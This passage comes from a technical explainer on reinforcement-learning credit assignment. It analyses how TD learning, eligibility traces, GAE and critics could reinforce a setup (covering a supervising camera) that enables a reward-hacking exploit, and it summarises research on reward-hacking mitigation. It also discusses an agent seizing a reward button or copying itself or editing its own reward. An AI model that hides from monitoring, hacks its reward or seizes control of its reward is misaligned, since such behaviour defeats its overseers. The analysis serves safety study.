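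This can happen even if the agent sees the camera at every step except step 6. The critic would learn correct values for steps 7 to 10, but its estimate at step 6 would be 1.02 whether or not the camera was covered, and information about the ending reaches steps 1 to 5 only through that estimate. *RUDDER* states that for a task with a delayed reward to fit the standard theory, its states have to store whatever earlier events affect that reward. An agent with a memory can meet this requirement itself if it learns to remember whether the camera was covered.

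A neural network can also receive an image of a covered camera without having learned to recognize the cover. *TD or Not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared how well Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets train a network to process images. The researchers trained networks on a three-dimensional shooting game, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained the rest. Networks whose image layers had learned from Monte Carlo targets scored 32 to 35, compared with 18 to 20 for bootstrapped targets. The researchers' explanation is that Monte Carlo targets are real outcomes from the start of training, while bootstrapped targets depend on a network that can't yet process images well.

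The same study varied the delay of rewards in a maze where an agent collects health kits. Its Monte Carlo learner added up rewards over the next 32 steps, and its TD learners bootstrapped after 5 or 20 steps. A 2-step delay reduced performance by 30–40% for the 5-step learners and by 8–12% for the others. At 8 steps, the 5-step learners could hardly survive an episode, and at 32 steps every method failed. The Monte Carlo learner held up best throughout. But when the only reward came at the end of the episode, it reached an average health of 43, against 76 for 20-step Q-learning. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute this gap to the Monte Carlo learner's limited horizon. None of the learners used pure one-step targets or complete returns, so the results mainly show the effect of target length, and longer targets usually did better under delay.

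### Errors that add up over long horizons

A critic with a separate number for every state eventually removes its errors in a task like the running example. A neural-network critic keeps some error in every estimate, and Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show exactly how these errors combine. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the estimate at step *t* exceeds its own one-step target. In a deterministic chain without discounting, whose final value the critic knows, the total error at step *t* is the sum of all such gaps from there to the end:

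$$V(s_t) - V^{\text{true}}(s_t) = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

where *H* is the length of the chain. If the gaps are random and nearly independent, the typical error at the start is about $\sqrt{H \times L}$, where *L* is the average squared gap, which is also the loss that training tries to minimise. If they all have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to *H*.

In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of the covered-camera state is enough to cancel the credit for preparing. Nine estimates separate that state from the end of the episode, so random gaps of about 0.033 each would be enough to produce that error, as would gaps of 0.011 if they were all negative. Squared, these gaps give losses of 0.0011 and 0.0001, which would look like success on a training chart. With a thousand steps between setup and exploit, random gaps of 0.003 would be enough.

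In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states, in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They trained one DQN with one-step targets and another that bootstrapped after 64 steps. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step network's value estimates were much less accurate, and their error increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates barely helped.

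Xu and colleagues repeated the test and found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Making the chain eight times longer should raise the accumulated error only about threefold if the gaps are random, or eightfold if they share a sign, so the gaps themselves must have grown too. One likely reason is that value spread back slowly, as in the ten-step example, and training ended before the goal's value had reached the early states.

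More data doesn't solve the problem at practical dataset sizes. Park and colleagues trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, and none could solve all the tasks. One method bootstrapped after a single step, and changing it to bootstrap after several steps improved its results on many tasks, with the same network. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such gains, finding that backing up values over *h* steps at a time can reduce the accumulated error by up to a factor of *h*. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) keep the one-step target but penalise the critic when its estimates conflict with the rewards that followed over several steps. This outperformed both one-step and multi-step targets.

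Discounting also limits the error, because mistakes more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. But it shrinks the exploit's reward in the same way, so a setup that far ahead of the exploit gets little credit.

The order of updates matters more as the chain gets longer. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares training estimates in random order with training each one only after the estimates it depends on. Training in dependency order had a larger advantage at longer horizons, because random-order training learned more often from values that had not yet converged.

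## What do eligibility traces change?

Full returns credit the setup immediately but are noisy, while one-step TD is less noisy but slower to credit it. TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, covers the range between them with one parameter, λ (lambda), that runs from 0 for one-step TD to 1 for full returns. In the ten-step chain with a learning rate of 0.1, closing half of the gap in the value of preparing takes 97 visits at λ = 0, 15 at λ = 0.9 and 7 at λ = 1.

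### The same update from two directions

A learner doesn't have to bootstrap after exactly one step. It can add up *n* actual rewards and then use the critic's estimate for the state it has reached, which gives the *n*-step return:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The target in TD(λ), called the λ-return, is a weighted average of all of these, in which each extra step multiplies the weight by λ:

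$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

At step 1 of the running example, with λ at 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09, and so on. Returns of ten steps or more all reach the end of the episode, so they equal the full return. Together they have a weight of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The remaining 0.61 goes to shorter returns, which each end with one of the critic's estimates.

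This is the forward view, and it requires the agent to wait for the later rewards. The backward view avoids the wait by giving every state an eligibility trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step. Each new TD error then updates all states at once, in proportion to their traces:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

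Here δ is the TD error, and the bracket is 1 if the agent is in state *s* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critic values every state at 1.0 and the exploit gives a reward of 2. The TD error at step 10 is then 1, and it updates the state just after preparing, eight steps earlier, with a weight of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. That state's estimate rises to 1.043 after a single hack, whereas one-step TD took nine episodes to change it at all.

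To see why the two views agree, write the λ-return in terms of the next step's λ-return and subtract the current estimate:

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\big(G_{t+1}^\lambda - V(s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

In both the forward and backward views, a TD error *k* steps after a state contributes to that state's update with weight (γλ)ᵏ. The forward view adds up the later errors for each state, while the backward view spreads each error over the earlier states. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) points out that the two views give exactly the same total update for each state only if the critic's weights stay fixed during the episode.

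### Where the credit appears

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used the same sum to estimate the advantage of an action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trains its policy on these estimates. Without discounting, a TD error nine steps later has a weight of 0.39 if λ is 0.9, and one 100 steps later has a weight of 0.006 if λ is 0.95.

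These weights apply to TD errors, and a reward produces a TD error only to the extent that the critic failed to predict it. The weights therefore don't measure the share of the exploit's credit that survives the delay. The table shows the average TD errors under the starting policy in episodes where the agent prepares.

| | Critic values every state at 1.0 | Accurate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (preparing) | −0.1 | +0.09 |
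| Steps 2 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 10 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average credit for preparing | −0.1 + 0.2λ⁹ | +0.09 at any λ |

With an accurate critic, the value estimate jumps as soon as the agent covers the camera. That action receives the jump as credit with a weight of 1, even when λ = 0 and the exploit is 100 steps away. Schulman and colleagues describe this as turning a delayed response into an immediate one. They also note that a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong, while a discount γ below 1 introduces bias however good the critic is.

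When the critic is accurate, later TD errors add only noise, so a lower λ needs fewer episodes to distinguish preparing from skipping. By the two-standard-error test, this takes about 9,500 episodes at λ = 1, 4,000 at 0.9 and 370 at 0.5. At λ = 0, there is no noise to average out.

A high λ shortens the period in which a critic that is still learning misleads the policy. If both the critic and the advantage estimate use a λ of 0.9, the average credit for preparing turns positive after the agent has covered the camera 4 times, compared with 87 times under one-step TD.

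Real critics fall between the two columns, which probably explains why fairly high values of λ work well. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. One-step estimates had too much bias to perform well. For standing up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well.

### A threshold when the state hides the setup

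When the state never records whether the camera is covered, the critic's estimate stays at 1.02 from step 2 onwards, so the TD error at step 1 contains only the cost of preparing. The exploit's effect appears at step 10, where the reward averages 1.2 after preparing and 1.0 after skipping. This difference of 0.2 reaches step 1 with a weight of λ⁹, so the expected difference in credit between preparing and skipping is

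$$-0.1 + 0.2\,\lambda^9$$

The formula gives the true difference, 0.1, only at λ = 1, and it gives the right sign only if λ is above about 0.926.

The threshold falls if the agent uses the exploit more often. The last column below shows how often the agent must try the exploit at step 10 for preparing to earn more credit than skipping.

| λ | Weight across nine steps | Credit for preparing minus credit for skipping | Exploit rate needed |
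|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.073 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | −0.023 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | +0.026 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | +0.083 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | +0.100 | 10% |

At λ = 0.9, training discourages preparing at first, but it also slowly encourages the exploit, which still earns reward in the 10% of episodes where the camera happens to be covered. If the exploit rate passes 26% before the agent has almost stopped preparing, the credit for preparing becomes positive and the agent can learn the hack. Below a λ of about 0.77, even an agent that always tries the exploit would learn not to prepare. With 100 steps between setup and exploit, that threshold rises to 0.977.

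A λ just above the threshold isn't much use either. At λ = 0.95 the returns are less noisy than at λ = 1, but the difference to detect shrinks from 0.1 to 0.026, so the two-standard-error test takes about 89,000 episodes instead of 9,500. For a hidden setup, full returns (λ = 1) have the least bias and take the fewest episodes.

The effect of λ depends more on how many states hide the camera than on the length of the delay. If only step 6 hides the camera, credit is multiplied by λ only once on the way back. The formula becomes −0.1 + 0.2λ, so any λ above 0.5 gives the right sign. Each additional step that hides the camera multiplies the credit by λ again.

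Cichosz mentions an early suggestion of this idea, that TD with λ above 0 should suffer less when the state leaves out relevant history. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*. If the critic can represent the true values, λ affects only the speed and noise of learning, but otherwise it also changes the solution that learning reaches.

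Giving the agent memory can remove the cause of the problem. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combines traces with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations. On a memory task of adjustable length, this agent assigned credit over longer chains than agents that had no memory or whose memory was trained with a cruder method.

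### Why the best λ falls during training

Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, proved how the error of TD(λ) depends on λ. They analysed a simplified version that learns in phases. In each phase, the learner collects *n* new trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of its λ-returns. Let Err be the largest error in any state's value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here a chance of failure, not a TD error),

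$$\text{Err}_t \le \min_k\left\{\frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^k}{1-\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{(\gamma\lambda)^k}{1-\gamma\lambda}\right\} + \frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\text{Err}_{t-1}$$

The part in braces is the variance. It includes the noise in the first *k* rewards and the largest possible error from the rest, which have little weight. The bound uses the *k* that gives the lowest total. The variance part grows with λ because more of the random rewards enter the target. The last term is the bias from the learner's previous estimates, and it shrinks as λ rises. With γ at 0.9, each phase carries over 90% of the old error at λ = 0, 47% at λ = 0.9 and none at λ = 1.

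In one of Kearns and Singh's examples, with 3,000 trajectories per state and δ = 0.1, the error bound starts at 1. With λ = 1, it drops to about 0.81 after one phase and stays there. With λ = 0, it is 0.95 after one phase, but falls below 0.81 by the fifth and approaches 0.48. A high λ is therefore better while the old estimates are poor, but once they improve enough that noise in the returns is the larger problem, a low λ is better. Kearns and Singh derived a schedule that lowers λ as training proceeds, and its error bound is lower than that of any fixed λ.

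They tested the idea on a ring of five states, using *n*-step returns in place of λ-returns. Longer returns learned faster but ended with larger errors, as the theory predicts, and a schedule that shortened them over time did better than any fixed length. The bound is of little use for the running example, because without discounting it allows all of the learner's old error to carry over at any λ below 1.

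The argument for lowering λ also holds only if the critic's error can keep shrinking. When the setup is hidden, the error can't keep shrinking, and lowering λ could undo what the agent learned earlier. An agent that started at λ = 1 might learn to prepare for the exploit, but once λ fell below the threshold for its current exploit rate, training would begin to discourage that preparation.

### Credit for paths from earlier episodes

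An ordinary trace starts from zero in each episode, so it credits only what the agent did in that episode. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replaced it with a learned average of the traces from all the times the agent has reached the present state:

$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}[e_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad \Delta w_t = \alpha\,\delta_t\, z(s_t)$$

where *w* stands for the critic's weights. A surprise then updates every path that has tended to lead to this state, including paths the agent didn't take this time.

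The paper illustrates the difference with a grid in which the agent moves randomly right or down from the top left corner to the bottom right. Only the final action can earn a reward, which is 1 point with probability 0.2. In the run shown, the first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(0) updated only the last state, while TD(λ), with λ at 0.9, updated the states along that episode's path. Expected traces also updated states along the paths of the six earlier, unrewarded episodes.

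With expected traces, a setup can gain credit even if no exploit has ever followed it. Suppose the agent can cover the camera with a box or a cloth, and the state at step 10 shows only that the camera is covered. In four episodes it uses the box and then finishes normally. In the fifth it uses the cloth, tries the exploit and gets a reward of 2. With λ at 0.9, an ordinary trace credits the cloth with a weight of 0.39 and the box with nothing. The expected trace splits the same total according to how often each method led to the covered state, giving the box 0.31 and the cloth 0.08. This is reasonable, since the exploit would have worked just as well with the box. If there is only one way to cover the camera, as in the running example, an ordinary trace already credits it after the first complete hack, so expected traces add little.

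Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the state contains everything relevant to the future, expected traces produce the same average update as ordinary ones, with equal or lower variance. In a test with up to 128 parallel chains that all led to the same final state, the error of TD(λ) grew quickly with the number of chains, while expected traces performed much better. Expected traces also sped up learning in the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

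The condition on the state is crucial when the setup is hidden. If the state at step 10 doesn't show whether the camera is covered, the average trace mixes episodes with and without the preparation, and a successful exploit credits both preparing and skipping. The paper proves that for linear critics, under a mild condition, fully expected traces converge to the same values as TD(0) for any λ. So if the critic's input doesn't show whether the camera is covered even at step 6, a critic trained with these traces would again undervalue preparing, although ordinary traces with λ above 0.5 would get the sign right.

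In *Selective Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022) reduced a similar problem by giving less weight to unreliable states and bootstrapping from them less. When they added heavy noise to about half the frames of Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with expected traces did far worse, but it recovered its original performance once the algorithm gave the noisy frames less weight.

### Traces with neural networks

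When the critic is a neural network, the trace stores gradients, which record how each weight affected the estimates for recent states. These gradients can go out of date as the network changes during the episode. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-state example in which a better-than-expected outcome made TD(λ) lower the value of the preceding state instead of raising it. A setup could lose credit in the same way, even if λ is high enough for credit to reach it. The problem doesn't arise with linear critics, whose gradients don't depend on the weights.

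For years, most deep reinforcement learning avoided traces and trained on stored batches of experience. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested three popular algorithms without those batches, on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. The algorithms performed close to random when they had to learn from each transition once and then discard it. The researchers then combined traces with normalised inputs and rewards, more stable network layers and a limit on the size of each update, and the resulting agents often matched methods that store experience. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results from choosing each step size according to how much the prediction or policy should change.

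Elelimy and White found that Adam, the optimiser used in most deep learning, creates a further obstacle. Adam sets each weight's step size from the size of its recent gradients. In the forward view, those gradients include TD errors that haven't happened yet, so no trace computed during the episode can reproduce the update. Their own optimiser calculates step sizes without the TD errors and applies them inside the trace, so the two views match again. On seven simulated control tasks, their actor-critic agents were comparable to or better than PPO in most cases. On five small Atari-like games, their Q-learning agents beat an earlier streaming method in all five but scored lower than DQN in two.

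All these agents used a λ of 0.8, which gives a TD error nine steps later a weight of 0.13 and one 100 steps later a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The Q-learning versions also cut the trace whenever the agent explores. The agents therefore depend almost entirely on the critic to assign credit over long delays, and their scores are weak evidence that traces alone could credit a setup action long before the exploit.

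## Can a critic value a position because an exploit is available from it?

So far, the critic has learned the value of a covered camera from episodes in which the agent covered that same camera. A critic that generalises can also apply that value to cameras the agent has never covered. Training can then reinforce covering a new camera, although the exploit has never earned any reward there and may not work.

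### A covered camera in a second room

Suppose the critic is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of a state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It gives every state a value of 1.0, plus a weight *w* if the camera is covered. For simplicity, only *w* changes. In the first room, the agent now tries the exploit 80% of the time when the camera is covered. A state with the camera covered is worth 1.8 there, so *w* has settled at 0.8.

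The agent then enters a second room with its own camera. It has never covered this one, but doing so immediately raises the critic's estimate from 1.0 to 1.8. The one-step TD error for preparing is

$$-0.1 + 1.8 - 1.0 = 0.7$$

and the TD error for skipping is 0. If the agent prepares 10% of the time in this room, the average push on the preparing logit is 0.063, seven times the correct push at the start of training in the first room.

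If the exploit works in the second room and the agent uses it 80% of the time there too, preparing is better by 0.7, and the critic has let the agent skip a long search. If the exploit doesn't work, or the agent never tries it, preparing gains nothing and loses 0.1. The first TD error is the same in every case because the critic has not yet received any data from later in the second room.

### The condition on λ

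This credit depends on how much weight the update gives to the critic's estimates for later states. Without discounting, the generalised advantage estimate from the previous section can be rearranged as

$$\hat{A}_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big[r_{t+k} + (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+k+1})\big]$$

Each later state's value appears twice in the sum of TD errors, first with a plus sign as the value of the next state, then one step later with a minus sign as the value of the current state. The second appearance has an extra factor of λ, so adding the two leaves the value with a factor of 1 − λ.

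At λ = 1, the later estimates all cancel, leaving the return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so it can't create credit on average, even if its estimate for the covered camera is badly wrong. Discounting changes the factor on the later estimates to γ(1 − λ), which is still zero at λ = 1.

In the second room, the estimates for steps 2 to 10 each include the extra 0.8, and their weights add up to 1 − λ⁹. If covering the camera has no payoff there, the average credit for preparing minus the credit for skipping is

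$$-0.1 + 0.8\,(1 - \lambda^9)$$

| λ | Credit with 9 steps between setup and exploit | Credit with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 0.9 | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| 0.95 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| 0.99 | −0.03 | +0.41 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In the ten-step task, training with any λ below about 0.985 at first rewards a setup that can only lose reward. A longer delay makes this worse because the disappointing outcome then counts for less in the credit given to step 1.

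Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, derived a general formula for the error when an update uses the critic's action values in place of the true ones:

$$\nabla J - \nabla^{\text{critic}} J = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\theta}\big[\delta(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d_\theta$ describes how often the policy visits each state and action, and δ is the critic's average TD error there, held fixed when taking the gradient. The formula shows that the usual update ignores how changing the policy changes how often the agent reaches states where the critic is wrong. In the second room, preparing leads to a step 10 where the average TD error is −0.8. Adding this to the initial 0.7 gives the true figure of −0.1.

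Wen and colleagues correct for this with a second critic that treats the first critic's TD errors as rewards. In their experiments, this helped existing actor-critic methods learn faster and reach better final performance. The second critic would still need some experience in the new room to learn about the −0.8.

The condition on λ applies when the critic is used only to train a separate policy. A Q-learning agent chooses actions by comparing their learned values, so a high value for covering the camera changes its behaviour directly, even if it learned that value from full returns. A policy network can also generalise without the critic. An agent trained at λ = 1 to cover one camera may cover the next because the two look alike, but on average, further training will reinforce this only if it increases the return.

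### Does early credit require a model?

REINFORCE can't favour the setup in the second room before the exploit has produced reward there, because nothing in the algorithm predicts that reward. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that a critic's ability to predict makes it somewhat like a model, even though researchers usually call actor-critic methods "model-free". The critic predicts how much reward to expect, though not what the agent will see next. If that expectation rises after an action, the action was probably good.

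Demski starts from a difference in feedback between learning to predict and learning to act. A program that makes predictions eventually receives the right answer, which shows how to adjust, but a program that acts receives only the result of the action it chose, not what the alternatives would have brought. Demski therefore suggests that learning to act needs two levels, one that learns to predict value and another that uses those predictions to improve behaviour.

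In the comments, one reader objected that REINFORCE has only one level and works reasonably well, and that a critic only makes it more efficient. Demski replied that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into episodes, which is a very simple built-in model of which rewards an action could have caused. The reader then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward updates all earlier actions but gives older ones less weight. Demski first called this another fixed and rather bad model, but then conceded that the mistakes should average out. The fading weights could express how much the agent cares about distant rewards. On this view REINFORCE is a plausible counterexample, although Demski thought it might still need an environment where similar situations keep recurring.

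The concession is right about the weights, which are equivalent to a discount. In the running example, with a factor of 0.9 per step, the exploit's average benefit of 0.2 under the starting policy counts for only 0.08 at step 1. Preparing at step 1 therefore loses more reward than it gains, because the discount changes the objective. REINFORCE can assign credit without a learned model, but only after the reward arrives.

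### How the value corrects itself

If the exploit doesn't work in the second room, every episode with a covered camera ends with a reward of 1 where the critic predicted 1 + *w*, so the TD error at step 10 is −*w*. With one-step TD and a learning rate of 0.1, *w* shrinks by a tenth on average each time and is below 0.1 after 20 such episodes. Training then discourages preparing. The separate-number critic needed 87 visits to learn the value of preparing. This correction is much faster because steps 2 to 10 share one weight, so each update changes the values of all of them.

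During those 20 episodes, the borrowed credit can also help the agent find an exploit that does work. An agent that tries the exploit 1% of the time when the camera is covered would normally stop preparing before it learned the exploit. With the borrowed credit, it has an 18% chance of trying the exploit at least once before the credit for preparing turns negative.

Because the rooms share a weight, failures in the second room also lower the estimate in the first. If the agent covers the camera equally often in both rooms and keeps its 80% exploit rate in the first, *w* settles at about 0.4. One-step credit for preparing is then 0.3 in both rooms, so training keeps rewarding a useless setup in the second. The critic can correct this only if it has a feature that distinguishes the rooms.

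The correction also depends on the agent continuing to cover the camera. An overestimate encourages the agent to keep doing so, which corrects the estimate, but an underestimate can last much longer because the agent has less reason to try again. Some actions leave no chance for correction. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes gives the examples of an agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function. The value estimate would change too late to help.

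### Overestimation from the maximum

A critic can overvalue a covered camera even without experience from another room, because the maximum in Q-learning's target tends to select estimates that are too high. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by about 0.56σ on average.

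Suppose that both choices at step 10 give a reward of 1 whether or not the camera is covered. The agent has seldom covered the camera, so its estimates for the covered state have errors of about 0.2, while its estimates for the uncovered state are accurate. Taking the maximum of the two estimates for the covered state raises its estimated value by about 0.11, slightly more than the reward the agent loses by preparing. If the agent also chose between two equally good actions at each of steps 2 to 9, the overestimates would add up as values were passed back to step 1, and errors of only 0.02 would be enough to offset that loss.

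This false credit arises because the value estimates are noisier for the covered camera than for the uncovered one. If both were equally noisy, the overestimates would cancel when the agent compared preparing with skipping. A rarely used setup is therefore more likely to get false credit than a familiar action, at least until the agent has tried it often enough for the errors to shrink.

### Valuing whatever came before the reward

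A critic can also credit something that only accompanies the exploit. Suppose a lamp in the first room lights up whenever the camera is covered. If the critic has one feature for the lit lamp and one for the covered camera, and both weights start at zero, every TD error changes them equally and each ends up at 0.4. In a second room, where the agent can switch on a lamp for a reward of −0.1, switching it on produces a TD error of 0.3, even though the lamp never helped produce the exploit's reward. Episodes with the lamp on and the camera uncovered would eventually move the two weights apart.

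The order of learning also matters. If the lamp appears only after the critic has learned a weight of 0.8 for the covered camera, the TD error already averages zero, so the lamp's weight stays near zero. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, a similar effect in animal learning. The essay uses it to explain why an agent that learns how its reward signal works won't necessarily want the signal itself, since something else may already predict the reward.

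In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes applies the idea to an agent that gets reward when a person presses a physical button. After a few presses, each followed immediately by reward, credit assignment will easily attach value to the press. The agent will then want the button pressed, as a person can come to want a drug after trying it. Its operators could offer presses in exchange for work, but Byrnes considers this a terrible plan because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button.

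The critic should learn to value states with a covered camera in the same way. The agent covers the camera nine steps before the exploit, but the camera stays covered and is still in view when the reward arrives.

One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting to press the button. People with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, and the agent might come to want something only loosely related to the press. Byrnes replied that people have competing drives, which the plan would remove from the agent or keep weak, and that an agent that keeps learning would soon correct a mistaken desire. For example, it would get no reward if it got someone to press a different red button. As in the second room, the agent has to act and learn from the result to make this correction.

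Another commenter compared the post with AI safety researcher Alex Turner's argument that a trained agent does not end up pursuing reward. In Turner's account, an agent rewarded for putting away trash comes to value putting away trash, and avoids the button because pressing it might change its values. Byrnes answered that the two arguments are compatible, because Turner denies that every agent will want the button, while Byrnes claims only that someone could deliberately train one that does. He added that Turner was probably thinking of model-free methods such as PPO, whereas the button argument concerns agents that plan.

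That difference affects how quickly a generalised value can change behaviour. A planning agent uses its learned values to evaluate a plan before carrying it out, so a high value for covered cameras could lead it to cover a new one straight away. PPO doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so the critic's value estimates affect the policy only through training, and only if λ is below 1.

A third commenter asked how far back from the button the value would spread, for instance to a person walking towards it, or even to gaining useful knowledge. In the running example, TD learning gives value to every state that reliably leads to the exploit, right back to the moment after preparing. This is less certain for the agents Byrnes has in mind, because the argument rests largely on comparisons with human brains and assumes that a few rewards would be enough, whereas the simple TD learners in this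 example need more.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to directly measure whether a critic values a state more highly because an exploit is available from it, before the agent has used the exploit there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the closest measurement, from agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could do equally well by learning to reach the end or to reach the coin. The researchers compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic gave high value to reaching the end rather than to the coin.

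This shows that a critic can value a position because of what used to happen there, although the original reward was legitimate. The policy also didn't follow the critic exactly. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching a wall near the end, but the policy moved past the wall and kept going right. So even if a critic gave a high value to states where the camera is covered, the agent might not cover the camera.

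*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses learned values to prevent hacking. The method first trains a critic and a reward model on data without the hack. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, it trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it, and scores both policies using the current reward model and critic. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the ordinary learners hacked the reward, while agents using this method performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

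In one grid world, the shortest path crosses a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during pretraining, and the critic generalised from those episodes. Its estimates gave lower scores to policies that used the cell more often, even though crossing it unsupervised carried no penalty. Generalisation therefore discouraged the exploit in this case, but Opryshko and colleagues note that the method may fail to prevent an exploit if the estimates already assign value to it.

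They also tried comparing the policy before and after each training step, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. They attribute this to the policy changing only after the critic has begun to value the new behaviour, by which time the critic and reward model both score it favourably. That matches the order of events in the second room. But the scores combine predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, so they don't isolate the value of a state from which the agent could hack.

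The ordinary learners, DDQN and TD3, both have protection against overestimation, but this didn't stop them from hacking because the hacks did raise the reward they observed. In a separate test, the researchers removed the check on new experiences and trained the agents on the predictions of a frozen reward model. These agents matched agents trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. But in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed. Because the reward model was frozen, the rewards the robot received couldn't correct it.

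## Can training join a setup from one episode to an exploit from another?

Stitching means combining parts of different episodes into a behaviour that no single episode contained. If training can stitch, an agent could learn a complete hack from records in which nobody carried one out. Training on full returns can't stitch in the running example, because preparing gets credit only for what followed it in the same episode. TD learning and Q-learning can stitch if the episode with the setup and the episode with the exploit pass through states that the learner treats as the same.

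### Two halves of a hack

This example leaves out the random rewards, and the agent learns from a fixed log in which no episode contains both the setup and the exploit. In 100 episodes, the agent covers the camera and then finishes normally, for a return of 0.9. In another 100, someone has left a box in front of the camera, so the episode begins at step 2 with the camera covered. The agent then tries the exploit and gets 2. In the remaining episodes, it skips and gets 1.

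The state with the camera covered at step 2 occurs in 200 episodes, half of which go on to earn 1 and half to earn 2. TD therefore values that state at 1.5 and preparing at −0.1 + 1.5 = 1.4. Q-learning uses the better of the two endings, so it values the state at 2 and preparing at −0.1 + 2 = 1.9.

| Method | Covered camera at step 2 | Preparing | Skipping | Exploit rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
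| Full returns | not used | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0% |
| TD | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 100% |

Preparing is worth 0.9 plus the exploit rate, so each of these values is correct for some agent. The full-return value is correct for the agent in the first 100 episodes, which never tried the exploit. The TD value is correct for an agent that behaves like the average of the two groups, but no episode in the log came from such an agent.

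A critic trained on full returns would also value the covered camera at 1.5, since that is the average return from there. As in the second room, that estimate affects the credit for preparing only if λ is below 1. The TD error at step 10 of the preparing episodes is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, with a weight of λ⁹ at step 1, so the estimated value of preparing is

$$1.4 - 0.5\,\lambda^9$$

which is above 1.0 for any λ below about 0.975. If 100 steps separated the setup from the exploit, any λ below about 0.998 would be enough.

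### When paths have to meet

TD gains from combining episodes only when different paths lead into the same state. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrate this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors to each version click through to the same checkout page, and a few of those buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for each version is the share of its own visitors who bought. The TD estimate is that version's click rate multiplied by the purchase rate at checkout, which TD can learn from visitors to all 100 versions.

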